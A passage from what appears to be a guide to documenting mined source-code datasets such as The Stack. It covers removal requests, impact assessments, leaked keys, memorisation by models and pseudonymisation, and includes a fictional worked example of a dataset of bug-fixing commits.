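The effect of a removal request depends on whether the team removes the repository before or after deduplication. If it removes the repository before, someone else's near-copy of a file may take that file's place in the training release. If it removes the repository after, the file disappears from the release, because the team has already discarded the near-copies. The order is worth stating in the datasheet.

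### Archives and former names

There are good reasons to keep some collections unchanged. Di Cosmo describes the Software Heritage archive as a single linked record of all versions and all history, with some 50 billion items from more than 5,000 platforms, and lists integrity among its guarantees. Researchers rely on the archive to show that a piece of code existed in a certain form at a certain time, which they couldn't do if authors could change archived versions.

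Software Heritage's *Content policy* sets out a strict review for changes to its archive. Staff check the original licence and whether the code is still online, and may look at personal information that the requester provides. The policy warns of people who ask to remove an open-source version after switching to a closed licence, or to delete code that others wrote. Removing a project from The Stack doesn't remove it from the archive, so a code author who wants it removed from both has to make separate requests.

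GitHub has its own archive programme, which includes public repositories by default. Owners can switch off "Preserve this repository" in the settings, but according to GitHub this only keeps the repository out of future archives.

Requests involving names are the hardest to handle. Someone who has changed their name, for example after marriage or a gender transition, may find their old name in thousands of commits and may have strong reasons for not wanting strangers to connect it with the new one. EU law gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, though an archive can argue that its record accurately reproduces the original commit.

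Git also creates a technical obstacle, because it calculates each commit's ID from its contents, including the author's name and the previous commit's ID. If an archive changes the name in one old commit, that commit's ID changes, and so do the IDs of all the commits that follow. Links to these commits from papers, bug reports and other software would then break.

An archive can avoid this by leaving the stored commits alone and keeping a separate table that matches old names to current ones, so that its website can display the current name. Git has a feature for this called mailmap. But the table connects the two names, so publishing it would defeat the purpose for many of the people it is meant to help. Anyone who downloads the raw data also still gets the old name.

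An archive's reason for keeping a former name doesn't apply to a training dataset, which is a copy made for a particular purpose that nobody relies on as the permanent record. Its creators can put the new name into their own copy of the commits and keep the original commit IDs as labels, without changing the history stored elsewhere. The datasheet should mention that someone who follows an ID back to GitHub may still find the old name. The third version of The Stack has no commit records, but a former name can survive in its account names, its file headers and any text that the detector missed.

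### An adequate answer

For a dataset like the third version, the answers on notice, withdrawal and maintenance could read:

> We did not notify code authors individually, because [reason]. We announced the crawl at [links] on [date], [number] days before it began, and estimate that the notice reached [number] code authors. The full notice is at [link]. People can look up their code at [link]. Owners can ask us to remove some or all of their repositories, and a request to remove all of them [does or does not] cover repositories they create later. Contributors to other people's projects can ask us to [action], and people without a GitHub account can write to [address]. We reply within one month and take the code offline at the same time. So far we have received [number] requests, granted [number] and refused [number]. [Name] will handle requests until [date], and if nobody takes over we will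 withdraw the dataset. We no longer distribute the files of releases before [version]. We publish the hashes of removed files so that users can delete their own copies, but we cannot make them do so. Models that people trained on earlier releases, including [names], still reflect the removed code.

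## Analysing the impact on code authors

Removal requests protect only people who know about a dataset and decide to act. For everyone else, the creators have to work out in advance what could go wrong. Gebru and colleagues therefore ask whether anyone has analysed the potential impact of the dataset "and its use" on data subjects, the people the data is about. This means the creators also have to consider what other people might do with the data after its release.

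### Social impact is a different question

Most published code datasets come with a statement about social impact. On the card for the first version of The Stack, BigCode hopes that code models will help people from diverse backgrounds write better software, and warns of over-reliance on generated code and long-term effects on the job market. It also refers readers to a "broader impact analysis" and a risk assessment, which Kocetkov and colleagues identify as a section of OpenAI's 2021 paper on Codex and a 2022 hazard analysis by Khlaaf and colleagues.

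Both documents are about models that write code, and both appeared before BigCode released The Stack, so neither could assess it. The hazards BigCode takes from Khlaaf and colleagues are that a model might help someone write malware or might recommend code with security flaws. These would mostly harm people who use software, not the people whose code is in the dataset.

*The BigCode Project Governance Card* comes closer to an analysis of the impact on code authors, treating consent and privacy as dimensions of social impact alongside software security. BigCode's main privacy concern was that a model might reveal a password or token together with its owner's name or email address. This concern led to measures including redaction and the removal process. But the Governance Card does not set out who could be harmed, how likely each harm is or what risk remains after the measures.

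For the third version, Hugging Face kept the warnings about over-reliance, insecure code and the job market, and dropped the references to the two analyses. The card adds that the detection of personal information is imperfect, but describes no analysis of the effect on code authors. Changes in the job market would affect them, but would equally affect programmers whose code is not in the dataset. Hugging Face may have done an assessment and kept it private, as companies often do. From the card alone, a reader would have to answer the datasheet's question with "not known".

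### When EU law requires an assessment

Under Article 35 of the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), an organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment if its plans for personal data are likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The article mentions new technologies in particular. It also names three cases that always count, which the UK kept in its own version, *Data protection impact assessment and prior consultation*:

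- automated evaluation of people, including profiling, that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects
- large-scale use of specially protected data, such as health records or political opinions, or of data on criminal convictions
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of a publicly accessible area, which most likely means a physical place

A code dataset does not clearly fit any of these, but the list is not complete. Guidelines that the EU's regulators adopted in 2017, available from the Romanian regulator at dataprotection.ro, give nine warning signs, any two of which are normally enough to require an assessment. The Stack shows at least four. It is very large, it combines data from several sources, it probably includes children's work, and people use it to train a new kind of technology. A researcher who compares indentation in 200 licensed projects probably doesn't need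 an assessment, but should write down why. National regulators also publish lists of activities that require one. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing these with a single EU list, so creators should check the current rules.

An assessment includes at least a description of the plans and their purpose, a judgement of whether they are necessary and proportionate, an analysis of the risks to people, and measures to reduce those risks. Thomas Helbing's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (Article 35 GDPR)*, a lawyer's guide, stresses that the organisation must carry out the assessment at the planning stage. If a high risk remains despite the measures, the organisation has to consult the regulator before it starts. It should also ask the people concerned, or their representatives, for their views where appropriate. BigCode's workshops with 50 participants might have served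 as this consultation, but they took place in early 2023, after the crawl and the first release.

The part on necessity is likely to be the most uncomfortable for a dataset's creators, because they have to ask whether a less intrusive version would have been enough. Hugging Face offers the unredacted full release for research on the raw corpus and for custom filtering. These are reasonable purposes, but researchers could still pursue them if they had to apply for access, as they must for BigCode's annotated benchmark of personal information. The first version of The Stack requires users to accept its terms and share their contact details before they download it. Hugging Face's cards for the third version mention no such step.

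The law doesn't require an organisation to publish its assessment, though the regulators' guidelines encourage publishing at least a summary. A datasheet should give the assessment's outcome and link to it. It should also cover more than the law does, since data protection law barely addresses the harm to a programmer who loses credit for their work.

### Who could be harmed

An analysis can follow five steps: list the people affected, list the harms, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, choose measures, and record the risk that remains. The first step deserves care because the term "GitHub users" covers people who differ greatly.

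| People | What the dataset may contain | Why to consider them separately |
|---|---|---|
| Repository owners | Account name and all their public projects | They are the easiest to find and profile |
| Occasional contributors | Code, and sometimes a name in a comment | They cannot withdraw the project |
| Minors | School exercises, often under a real name | They may not foresee later consequences |
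| People named in files | Addresses in test data, names in comments or web pages | They may never have used GitHub |
| Holders of leaked credentials | Passwords and keys | They can lose money, and may be the author's employer or customer |

Hugging Face's preview of the training release shows ten repositories. One appears to come from a robotics contest for school teams, so teenagers probably wrote it. Another is a greetings page for a local club, which may well name members who had nothing to do with the code.

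Analysts usually estimate a risk by judging its likelihood and severity separately, from the point of view of the person harmed. The size of the dataset also matters. If a harm has a one-in-a-million chance of affecting any given person, a creator might reasonably ignore it in a study of 500 people, but in a dataset with 50 million people it would be expected to affect about 50. An analysis should therefore give both the risk to one person and the expected number of people harmed.

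### Leaked passwords and keys

A leaked key can do immediate damage, because whoever finds it may be able to run programs on the owner's cloud account at the owner's expense. Such keys get into training data. *Scrub It Out!* (2025) describes a scan of 5.3 million code samples from an open training set. The scan found apparent keys, email addresses or IP addresses in 939,665 samples, about 18 percent. It excluded local IP addresses and emails containing the word "example". But it searched for patterns and did not test whether the keys worked, so the total includes expired keys and probably many harmless strings.

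Some keys in training data work, and old keys can stay valid for years. In February 2025 the security company Truffle Security reported finding almost 12,000 working keys and passwords in an archive from Common Crawl, whose data many AI developers train on. GitGuardian, which scans public code for secrets, reported in 2025 that about 70 percent of the working secrets it had found in public repositories in 2022 were still valid.

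Nobody has published a comparable test of The Stack. As an illustration, if 100,000 real keys survived redaction in the training release and 1 percent of them worked, 1,000 people or companies would be exposed. The full release is riskier because it is unredacted. People who leak a key often delete the file but forget to cancel the key, so a dataset that copied the file before it was deleted still contains a working key.

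Besides redacting the keys they detect, creators can report them to the issuing companies, which can cancel the keys or warn their customers. A cancelled key is harmless in every copy of the dataset, including those already downloaded. Creators shouldn't test keys by logging in with them, because that may be illegal.

### What models repeat

A model trained on a dataset can memorise parts of it and reproduce them for people who have never seen the data. *Scrub It Out!* measured memorisation in two small code models, CodeParrot-small and CodeGen-350M-Mono. Each had memorised sensitive samples amounting to about 7 percent of all 5.3 million training samples. Among the roughly half a million samples counted for each model, the memorised share was 79 percent for CodeParrot-small and 73 percent for CodeGen.

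In 2022, Kocetkov and colleagues speculated that small models are unlikely to memorise their training data, to explain why test problems that had leaked into their training set hardly affected their results. Their models had 350 million parameters, the same size as CodeGen-350M-Mono, and the later result makes that explanation doubtful. However, a sample counts as memorised when its score passes a threshold, which doesn't mean that an ordinary user could get the model to reveal it.

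Ge, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation*, gave five commercial models from OpenAI and DeepSeek programming tasks that involved personal information and checked their output for leaks. They counted a value as a leak only if it appeared in public code on GitHub, in no more than 100 places, and two of the researchers judged from the context that it was real.

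| Confirmed leaks per 1,000 test cases | OpenAI models | DeepSeek models |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 25.5 | 39.2 |
| Names | 21.8 | 25.0 |
| Dates of birth | 50.0 | 22.5 |
| Secret keys | 20.0 | 15.0 |
| Medical records | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| All 15 kinds of information | 17.6 | 13.3 |

Ge and colleagues consider these figures a conservative lower bound, because some of the original repositories may have changed or disappeared since training. This is only partly convincing, because the highest rate was for dates of birth, and an invented date can easily match a real one somewhere on GitHub. The results for emails and keys are better evidence, since long strings rarely match by accident. The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The developers of the tested models haven't published the training data, so outsiders can't confirm where a value came from.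 With a model trained on The Stack, researchers could search the dataset itself.

The chance that a model reveals something about any one code author seems small. Even though the tasks invited personal information, fewer than 2 percent of the test cases produced a confirmed leak. A leak does almost no harm if it reveals an address the author still publishes, but it is serious if it reveals a working key or someone's medical details.

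*Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) found that code models memorise licence texts, probably because these occur so often, but also documentation, data structures and unique snippets. A person named in a widely copied header is therefore more exposed than someone who wrote a single script, and near-deduplication protects them to some extent. The paper also tests differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one example can influence the model. The usual form protects each example separately, so it would help less with a name that appears in thousands of files. A dataset's creators can only recommend differential privacy, because whoever trains the model decides whether to use it.

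### Unwanted contact and profiling

People whose email addresses appear in a dataset may receive surveys, job offers, advertising or fraudulent messages. Most of these are merely annoying, but a fraudster who knows which projects someone maintains can write a convincing message. BigCode and Hugging Face tell users not to use personal information for spam, though they have no obvious way to enforce this. Researchers add to the problem when they recruit developers for surveys through addresses scraped from public sources. *Worse Than Spam* (2017) discusses the ethics of this practice and cites El Emam's point that open-source developers probably never intended their work to be used for research.

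Profiling means using a person's data to judge or predict things about them, such as their productivity or how many bugs they introduce. The third version makes this easier because it groups files by repository and gives each repository's owner, dates, commit count and stars. A recruiter could rank candidates by code they wrote at 15. Someone could miss out on a job because of a poor ranking and never learn why, and the ranking might be based on coursework or on files that someone else wrote. For people with anonymous accounts, the greater danger is stylometry, which can identify them by their coding style.

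Researchers also profile people for good reasons. A tool that recommends the best reviewer for a change needs a record of what each reviewer has worked on, so it can't use anonymous data. Researchers can still keep the individual profiles private and publish only how often the recommendations were right.

### Lost credit

Almost everyone with code in a dataset faces some loss of credit, because a model trained on it normally doesn't name the people who wrote the code. This hardly matters for a student's exercise, but it matters more to a freelancer who gets work through a well-known library, or to a volunteer whose only reward is recognition.

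When BigCode released SantaCoder, it provided a search tool that let users check whether generated code matched the model's training data and see the likely sources. It released a similar tool for StarCoder. The tools are a good idea, but they help only if users check and the match is close enough to find. A company that trains its own model on The Stack would have to provide its own tool.

Code authors can also get credit they don't want. Since models memorise licence texts, a model could put a copyright notice with a real person's name on code that the person never wrote. False notices would partly justify the fear of legal liability that led some people to opt out of The Stack.

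### Does it matter that the code was already public?

Dataset creators often point out that they released nothing new. Kocetkov and colleagues write that the personal information in The Stack "is already exposed to the public on GitHub", though they still planned to remove it. This argument is good because an analysis should count only the harm that the dataset adds. Criminals already scan GitHub for fresh keys, and anyone who wants a developer's email address can often find it in the commit history, so on this view the dataset adds little harm.

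The usual reply is that collecting scattered facts in one place changes what people can do with them. Courts have accepted versions of this argument. In 1989 the US Supreme Court held that a compiled criminal record could stay private even though the individual entries were public somewhere, because finding them all would take a diligent search. In 2014 the EU's highest court ruled that a search engine can affect a person's privacy more than the web pages it links to, and may have to remove those links even if the pages stay online.

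The Stack makes code much easier to search. GitHub's code search requires an account and limits the number of results. According to Hugging Face, users can query the full release one programming language at a time, without downloading all of it. The full release also keeps files that their owners have since deleted. People who relied on being hard to find, or on deleting a mistake, lose that protection.

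The argument that a dataset does no further harm because its contents were already public holds for some harms better than others. It is strong for an account name that is still on GitHub, or an email address in the commit history of an active project. It is weak for a deleted repository, a key whose owner removed it, or an anonymous account that becomes linked to a real name. It also fails for information that was never lawfully public, such as a customer list that a careless employee uploaded. Creators can settle most cases by asking whether a stranger could cause the same harm today using GitHub alone, with about the same effort.

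### Choosing measures and recording what remains

The table below shows what a summary for the third version's training release might look like. The ratings are rough judgements, and a real assessment would give reasons for each.

| Harm | Likelihood for one person | Severity | Useful measures | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone uses a leaked key | Low | High | Redact keys and report them to issuers | Keys the detector missed |
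| A model repeats personal data | Low | Usually low, sometimes high | Redaction, near-deduplication | Missed items; models already trained |
| Unwanted contact | Low | Low, but high for fraud | Redact addresses | Commit IDs lead back to addresses |
| Profiling | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | Terms of use; leave out unneeded metadata | Creators cannot police copies |
| Lost credit | High | Usually low | Source information, search tools | Most models do not name sources |

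The full release would need a table of its own, with restricted access probably the most effective measure.

Dataset creators should not rate every remaining risk as low by default. If they can't estimate a likelihood, "not known" is more useful to readers than "low". They should also set a date for the next review, since the risks change even when the data doesn't. For example, better models make it easier to identify people by their coding style.

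### Ethical review

The datasheet includes a separate question about whether anyone conducted an ethical review. For mined code the answer is often no, because the rules may not require one. In the United States, university review boards follow federal rules that exempt much research on existing records if the identifiable information in them is publicly available. A researcher who copies public repositories and never contacts anyone may therefore need no full review. A company that pays for its own research generally doesn't need a board at all. BigCode had a working group on law, ethics and governance, which is better than nothing, but its members belonged to the project.

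Research that is exempt from ethics review can still harm people. *Should I Get Involved?* (2022) gives the example of a team that searches C++ projects for security flaws and then surveys developers. The ethics board approves the survey and requires the team to anonymise the answers. But if the team names the projects in which it found flaws, readers can identify the developers who wrote the flawed code. The paper calls these people "indirect participants", since they became part of the research without taking part in the survey.

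Ethics guidance for repository mining treats it as research on people, because repositories record how contributors work and argue with one another. Much of the guidance draws on the Menlo Report, a 2012 framework for computing research under which researchers should respect people's choices, weigh benefits against harms, treat people fairly, and act lawfully and openly. The guidance distinguishes between code that someone deliberately published under a licence and the commit records and discussions that became public along with it. Studying licensed code is fairly easy to defend, but studying the people who wrote it needs further justification.

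In practice, miners should:

- check whether the licence covers only the code or also the discussions and other records
- delete personal data they don't need as early as possible
- avoid naming individuals in publications
- leave out unlicensed projects unless the research requires them
- consider how someone could misuse the dataset before they release it
- report whether a board approved the work or exempted it

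Codabux, Fard and colleagues (2025) make ethics one of four learning objectives in *Teaching Mining Software Repositories*, a chapter for people who teach the method to master's and doctoral students. They also advise removing coursework and personal projects from studies of software development to improve data quality. The same filter would also keep many students and minors out of a dataset.

Protecting code authors can make research harder to check. *Should I Get Involved?* points out that researchers who publish only totals may face criticism from peer reviewers because nobody can repeat the work. *PHANTOM* states that the placeholder names and emails in its published histories do not hinder analysis, but any commit IDs left in such a history would still lead to the real names. It may be better to publish the totals and give the detailed records only to researchers who agree to protect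 them.

### An adequate answer

A team that has done no analysis can answer the question in a sentence or two:

> We have not analysed the impact on code authors. The social impact statement on our dataset card is about people who use code models.

A team that has done one might write:

> Yes. We completed a data protection impact assessment on [date], [number] days before the crawl began, and a summary is at [link]. We considered repository owners, other contributors, minors, people named in files and holders of leaked credentials. We consulted [groups] and changed [decision] as a result. We reported [number] keys to the companies that issued them. The most serious remaining risks are [risks], and we accept them because [reason]. [Board] reviewed the project and decided [outcome]. We cannot assess every model that others may train on the data. We will repeat the assessment by [date], or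 sooner if we learn that someone has come to harm.

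## A worked example: a dataset of bug-fixing commits

The makers of The Stack can argue, with some justification, that they could not write to everyone whose code they copied. Most datasets of mined code are much smaller, so their creators can't make that argument as easily. This example follows a fictional research group at a European university that wants to test tools for repairing bugs in Python programs and needs real repairs to test them on. The group's dataset and all the figures about them are also fictional.

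The group lists 40,000 public Python repositories on GitHub with at least 10 stars and randomly selects 3,000, 1,000 from each of three popularity bands. It then collects every 2025 commit in those repositories whose message mentions a fix or a bug, for a total of 60,000 commits from 9,000 distinct email addresses. Each row of the dataset holds the code change, commit message, repository path and commit ID.

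### Reading the questions before the crawl

The group first planned to download the full history of all 3,000 repositories and pick out the bug fixes later. Before collecting anything, the members read the datasheet questions, as Gebru and colleagues recommend. The question about notification led them to consider how many people they would have to notify. A trial on 100 repositories suggested that the full histories would contain about 45,000 email addresses, five times as many as the bug fixes alone.

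The study didn't need the other 36,000 addresses, so the group rewrote its program. It now copies one repository at a time to a temporary folder, saves the matching commits and deletes the rest. Making the temporary copy still counts as processing under EU law, but the group no longer holds a large store of personal data that it has to protect and explain. If the search words turn out to be too narrow, however, the group will have to crawl again, and some repositories will have disappeared by then.

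The European Data Protection Board similarly advises companies to define precise collection criteria and filters before they start, in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). The guidelines cover only private organisations, but universities must also follow the principle behind them, that nobody should collect more personal data than they need.

### What the sample represents

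| Stars | Repositories in the frame | Drawn | Weight | Share with tests | Commits collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–99 | 30,000 | 1,000 | 30 | 40% | 3,000 |
| 100–999 | 8,000 | 1,000 | 8 | 60% | 12,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 90% | 45,000 |

A repository's weight is the number of repositories in the frame that it stands for, which is the size of its band divided by the number drawn from it. Suppose a user of the dataset wants to know how many Python projects have automated tests. In the raw sample, 1,900 of the 3,000 repositories do, or 63.3 percent. With the weights, the estimate is much lower:

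(400 × 30 + 600 × 8 + 900 × 2) / 40,000 = 18,600 / 40,000 = 46.5%

The raw figure is wrong by almost 17 points because a third of the sample comes from the most popular repositories, which make up only a twentieth of the frame. Doubling the sample in each band would leave the raw figure at about 63 percent. The weighted estimate has a sampling error of about two points either way.

Equal bands were still a sensible choice, and they cause problems only when users don't know about them. If the group had drawn 3,000 repositories in proportion to the frame, only 150 would have had 1,000 stars or more, which is few for a separate study of large projects.

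The commits are skewed toward the top band even more than the repositories are, because busy projects fix more bugs. Three quarters of the rows come from that band. After weighting, each band accounts for roughly a third of the bug fixes in the frame (90,000, 96,000 and 90,000). A repair tool trained on the unweighted rows will therefore learn mainly how large, well-tested projects fix their bugs.

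A poor answer to the sampling question would be:

> The dataset is a random sample of 3,000 Python repositories.

This is accurate as far as it goes, since the group did draw the repositories at random, but anyone who relied on it would report 63.3 percent. A good answer would be:

> We listed 40,000 public Python repositories that had at least 10 stars on [date]. We drew 1,000 at random from each of three bands, so a repository's chance of selection was 1 in 30 (10–99 stars), 1 in 8 (100–999) or 1 in 2 (1,000 or more). Every row gives its repository's band and sampling weight. Estimates about all 40,000 repositories need these weights. We excluded repositories with fewer than 10 stars, which are probably most of those on GitHub. The weights aren't valid for estimates about people, because someone who contributes to several projects had several chances of selection.

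With this answer, a user can reproduce the 46.5 percent and see that the dataset offers little evidence about beginners' code. It also covers whether the dataset supplies what users need to adjust their results to a target population, a point Fröhling and colleagues include in Total Error Sheets.

### How many people 9,000 addresses represent

The group can't assume that its 9,000 addresses belong to 9,000 developers, because many people use more than one address and some addresses belong to more than one person. Mockus (2026), in *A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code*, matched 106.8 million author names and addresses from public commits to 62.7 million identities. At that ratio, the group's 9,000 addresses would belong to about 5,300 people. The true number is probably higher, since people have less opportunity to change addresses within one year.

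Unrelated people also share placeholder addresses such as root@localhost, and some authors are automated accounts. Such accounts made about 5 percent of the commits that Mockus examined. The same rate here would be about 3,000 commits.

The group could try to merge the addresses that belong to one person, but this is risky. Mockus found that linking every pair of records with a shared name or address joined about three million unrelated people into one. Even a correct merge can do harm, by connecting someone's anonymous account to one in their real name. The group doesn't need to know which addresses belong together, so it leaves them separate and writes "9,000 addresses, which probably belong to between 5,000 and 9,000 people".

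### Keep, drop or hash

The group then has to decide what to do with the names and email addresses, which are already public on GitHub. *A Dataset and an Approach for Identity Resolution* (2020), which describes a collection of 38 million commit author IDs, rejects publishing the emails in plain text because spammers could harvest them. Some people also never meant to publish their address. GitHub's *Private emails, now more private* (2017) announced a setting that blocks uploads containing a private address, to stop people from exposing it by accident.

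Many teams would hash the addresses instead, replacing each one with a code calculated from it. Although a hash can't be reversed, the same address always produces the same hash, so an attacker can hash a list of likely addresses and look for matches. At ten million hashes a second, which is a modest speed, hashing a list as long as Mockus's collection would take about 11 seconds. Names are even easier to recover this way. According to *Options for encoding names for data linking* (2018), Australia has fewer than 400,000 surnames in use, and hashing all of them takes seconds.

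A recruiter who already has a list of developers' addresses wouldn't have to guess. *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous* (2024), by staff of the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, describes a similar case. The agency alleged that BetterHelp, an online counselling service, sent Facebook hashed email addresses knowing that Facebook would undo the hashing and learn who was seeking help.

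A salt, random text added to each address before hashing, defeats this attack only if it stays secret. *Evolving Collaboration, Dependencies, and Use in the Rust Open Source Software Ecosystem* (2022) dropped developers' names and hashed their emails and logins with a random salt. *CIDR* (2026), a dataset of industrial source code, gives each author one consistent pseudonym made in a similar way and leaves the salt out of the release.

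Even a secret salt does little to protect authors' identities in the bug-fix dataset, because anyone can use the commit ID in each row to look up the author's name and email address. *Large-Scale-Exploit of GitHub Repository Metadata and Preventive Measures* (2019) explains how a program can collect such addresses from many public repositories. Removing the commit IDs wouldn't help much either, as long as people can search for the code on GitHub.

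| Option | Who can still find the author | What researchers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Keep names and addresses | Anyone who opens the file | Nothing |
| Plain hash | Anyone with a list of likely addresses, or who follows the commit ID | Names |
| Hash with a secret salt | Anyone who follows the commit ID | Names |
| Random author number within each repository | Anyone who follows the commit ID | Names, and links between projects |
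| Drop everything about the author | Anyone who follows the commit ID | Any way to tell which fixes share an author |

The group replaces each person's email address with a random number that differs from project to project. Researchers can still find out whether a few people fix most of a project's bugs, but the dataset doesn't link one person's work across projects. Because the numbers aren't computed from the addresses, nobody can check a guessed address against them. The group keeps a private table matching numbers to addresses so that it can handle removal requests.

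It also deletes the lines at the end of commit messages that credit co-authors, reviewers and people who reported the bug. These lines often contain full names and email addresses, and a team that cleaned only the author field would miss them.

None of this makes the data anonymous. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), another draft, advises judging public data from the viewpoint of everyone who will be able to get it. One of its three tests is whether someone could link a record to another record about the same person. PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3 part framework for ad data* gives the regulators' example of a board game shop whose purchase records match a public website where customers list their games. Failing a test only means further analysis is necessary, but the bug-fix dataset seems unlikely to pass that analysis when a stranger can find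 a commit author's name in a minute.

A poor answer to the question about identifying individuals would be:

> No. We hashed all email addresses, so the data is anonymous.

A good one would be:

> Yes. We replaced each author's name and address with a random number that is valid only within one repository, and we deleted credit lines from commit messages. Anyone can still find the author on GitHub through the commit ID, unless the repository is no longer available. Names may also remain in the code and in the rest of the messages.

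A company that believed the poor answer might conclude that data protection law doesn't apply and share the files freely. It would learn from the good answer that it is handling personal data.

### Shorter answers about people

Other questions about people need only a few sentences each, but short answers can still be wrong. The answer about sensitive data, for example, has to account for commit times. Git records the local time of each commit and its offset from universal time, which roughly indicate where the author was and whether they were working at night. The group needs only the date, so it discards the time and offset.

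To look for other sensitive material, two members read 500 commit messages drawn at random and found no remarks about anyone's health, religion or politics. With a sample of this size, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6 percent at 95 percent confidence, or about 360 of the 60,000 messages.

| Question | Poor answer | Good answer | Use to a reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the dataset identify subpopulations? | No. | No. We did not record or infer anyone's age, gender or country. | Knows that nobody can use it to test whether a tool works equally well for different groups |
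| Does it contain sensitive data? | No, it is only code. | We found none in 500 random messages, so up to about 360 of the 60,000 could contain some. We did not check the code. | Can decide whether to screen the messages before publishing any |
| Did the data come from the people themselves? | It is public data. | No. We copied it from GitHub, including the email addresses, which we used only to count and contact authors. | Can see where the addresses came from and what the group did with them |
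| Has anyone analysed the impact? | We expect no negative impact. | Yes. The summary is at [link]. The main remaining risk is that commit IDs lead to names. | Can check the reasoning and disagree with it |

### Telling 5,400 people

Of the 9,000 addresses, 3,600 are GitHub's no-reply addresses, and messages to them reach nobody. Each address still identifies an account because it contains the username, usually after an ID number, according to GitHub's *Email addresses reference*.

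That leaves 5,400 addresses that might work. Some are surely dead or made up, because Git accepts any address a user types in, as GitHub's *Setting your commit email address* explains. Software can send 5,400 emails in an afternoon, so the group can hardly claim under EU law that notifying people would take disproportionate effort. The greater difficulty is that GitHub's *Acceptable Use Policies* ban unsolicited emails, so the group asks GitHub before it writes to anyone.

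Suppose GitHub doesn't object. The group sends one email to each address within a month of collecting it and six weeks before the release:

> We are researchers at [university]. Our dataset of Python bug fixes includes [number] of your commits from 2025, which you can see at [link]. We found your email address in those commits. We will publish the dataset on [date] without your name or email address, but anyone can look these up on GitHub through the commit IDs. Until that date, you can ask us at [link] to leave your commits out. You can also ask us later, but we can't recall copies that other people have downloaded. At [link] you can read about your rights, our legal basis for using your data and how long we keep it. You don't need to reply, and we won't write again.

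About 900 emails bounce and 4,500 arrive, so the group reaches at most half of the 9,000 addresses directly. For everyone else, it publishes the notice on its website and sets up a page where people can look up a GitHub username. It considers opening an issue in each of the 3,000 repositories, which would reach some people behind no-reply addresses, but decides against it because GitHub would probably treat this as prohibited bulk activity.

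If GitHub objected to the emails, the group would have to rely on the public notice and get legal advice on whether that is enough. It should then report both GitHub's reply and the advice in the datasheet.

A poor answer on notification would be:

> Yes. We notified the developers by email.

A good answer would be:

> We could notify only some people by email. On [date], six weeks before the release, we emailed 5,400 addresses, and about 900 emails bounced. We didn't email the other 3,600 addresses because they can't receive mail. We published the same notice at [link] on the same day, but we don't know how many people saw it. The exact wording is at [link]. GitHub's reply to our request to send the emails is at [link].

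The poor answer omits that the emails didn't reach half of the addresses. The good answer lets a code author work out whether the group tried to contact them, and another research team copy the method and estimate its results.

### Consent after an objection period

By the release date 180 people have objected, and the group removes their 1,150 commits, which leaves 58,850. It may now be tempted to claim the agreement of the rest:

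> Yes. We emailed the developers and removed everyone who objected.

But nobody was asked to agree, and half of the addresses never got the email. The honest answer is:

> No, we did not ask for consent. We told people about the dataset where we could and removed the commits of the 180 who objected. We do not treat the others' silence as consent. There is therefore no consent to revoke, but anyone can still have their commits removed as described under maintenance.

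An ethics board or company that accepts only data collected with consent can rule the dataset out at once. Others can see that people had a real chance to object, which most mined datasets don't offer.

The group could have asked for consent in the same email and kept only the commits of people who said yes. At the response rate of the developer survey by Stalnaker and colleagues, which was under 2 percent, fewer than 90 of the 4,500 people would have replied, too few for the study. The group gives this reason in the datasheet so that readers can judge whether it is adequate.

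### Removal and upkeep

Each row is one commit, so the group can remove one person's commits without affecting anyone else's rows. It can therefore let every contributor withdraw their own work, not only repository owners as with The Stack.

The group needs to check who is asking. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026), which catalogues signed commits, treats the name in an ordinary commit as a claim, so the group doesn't accept a request just because the sender's name matches. The group emails a confirmation link to people with a working address, and people with a no-reply address log in to GitHub. Someone who has lost access to both, or whose name appears in another person's commit, can write to the group, and a member reads the request. In doubtful cases the group removes the row, because granting a false request removes only one commit in about 59,000, while wrongly refusing a request could leave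 someone exposed for years.

Removals also affect the sample. If maintainers of popular projects object more often than others, the top band shrinks and estimates about bug fixes shift. The group therefore publishes the number of commits removed from each band so that users can correct for the change. It doesn't publish the number for each repository, because in a small project that could reveal who objected.

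Deciding what to do with the private table is harder. While it exists, the group can use an email address to find all of a person's rows, but a thief could use it to connect the numbers to the addresses. The EDPB (2025) describes this kind of lookup table or secret key as the extra information that reconnects such data to a person. The group decides to keep the table on an encrypted drive for two years and then delete it. After that, people who want their commits removed will have to supply the commit IDs.

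A poor answer on maintenance would be:

> The authors will maintain the dataset. Please contact the first author with any questions.

In a research group, the first author is often a doctoral student who will leave within a few years. A good answer would be:

> [Name] handles requests until [date], and [name of permanent staff member] takes over after that. The shared address is [address]. Anyone can have their own commits removed at [link], and repository owners can have a whole project removed. We reply within one month, remove the rows and publish a new release. We take older releases offline and list the row numbers we removed, so that users can delete them from their own copies. We keep the table that links author numbers to email addresses until [date], when [name] will delete it and record the deletion here. If nobody can handle requests any longer, we will withdraw the dataset.

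Code authors then know whom to write to after the student has left, and can check on the promised date whether the group has deleted the table. Dataset users know to look for new releases and which rows to delete when one appears.

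## Judging a datasheet for a code dataset

Few real datasets come with answers as full as those in the bug-fix example. A reviewer or prospective user usually has a dataset card, perhaps a paper, and many unanswered questions, and has to work out which claims to believe and which gaps matter.

### What creators leave out

*Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) found that 71 percent of the more than one million public datasets on Hugging Face in September 2026 had a card file, but it didn't check whether the files were empty. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) did check, and found that in March 2023, 58 percent of datasets had a card file but almost half of those files were empty. If the same share of card files were empty in September 2026, only about 38 percent of datasets would have had any documentation on the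 site.

Popular datasets have more complete cards. In 2023, 86 of the 100 most downloaded datasets had cards with text under all five main headings of Hugging Face's template, compared with 8 percent of the documented datasets that nobody had downloaded. But the section on social impact, biases and limitations took up only 2.1 percent of the words in those top 100 cards.

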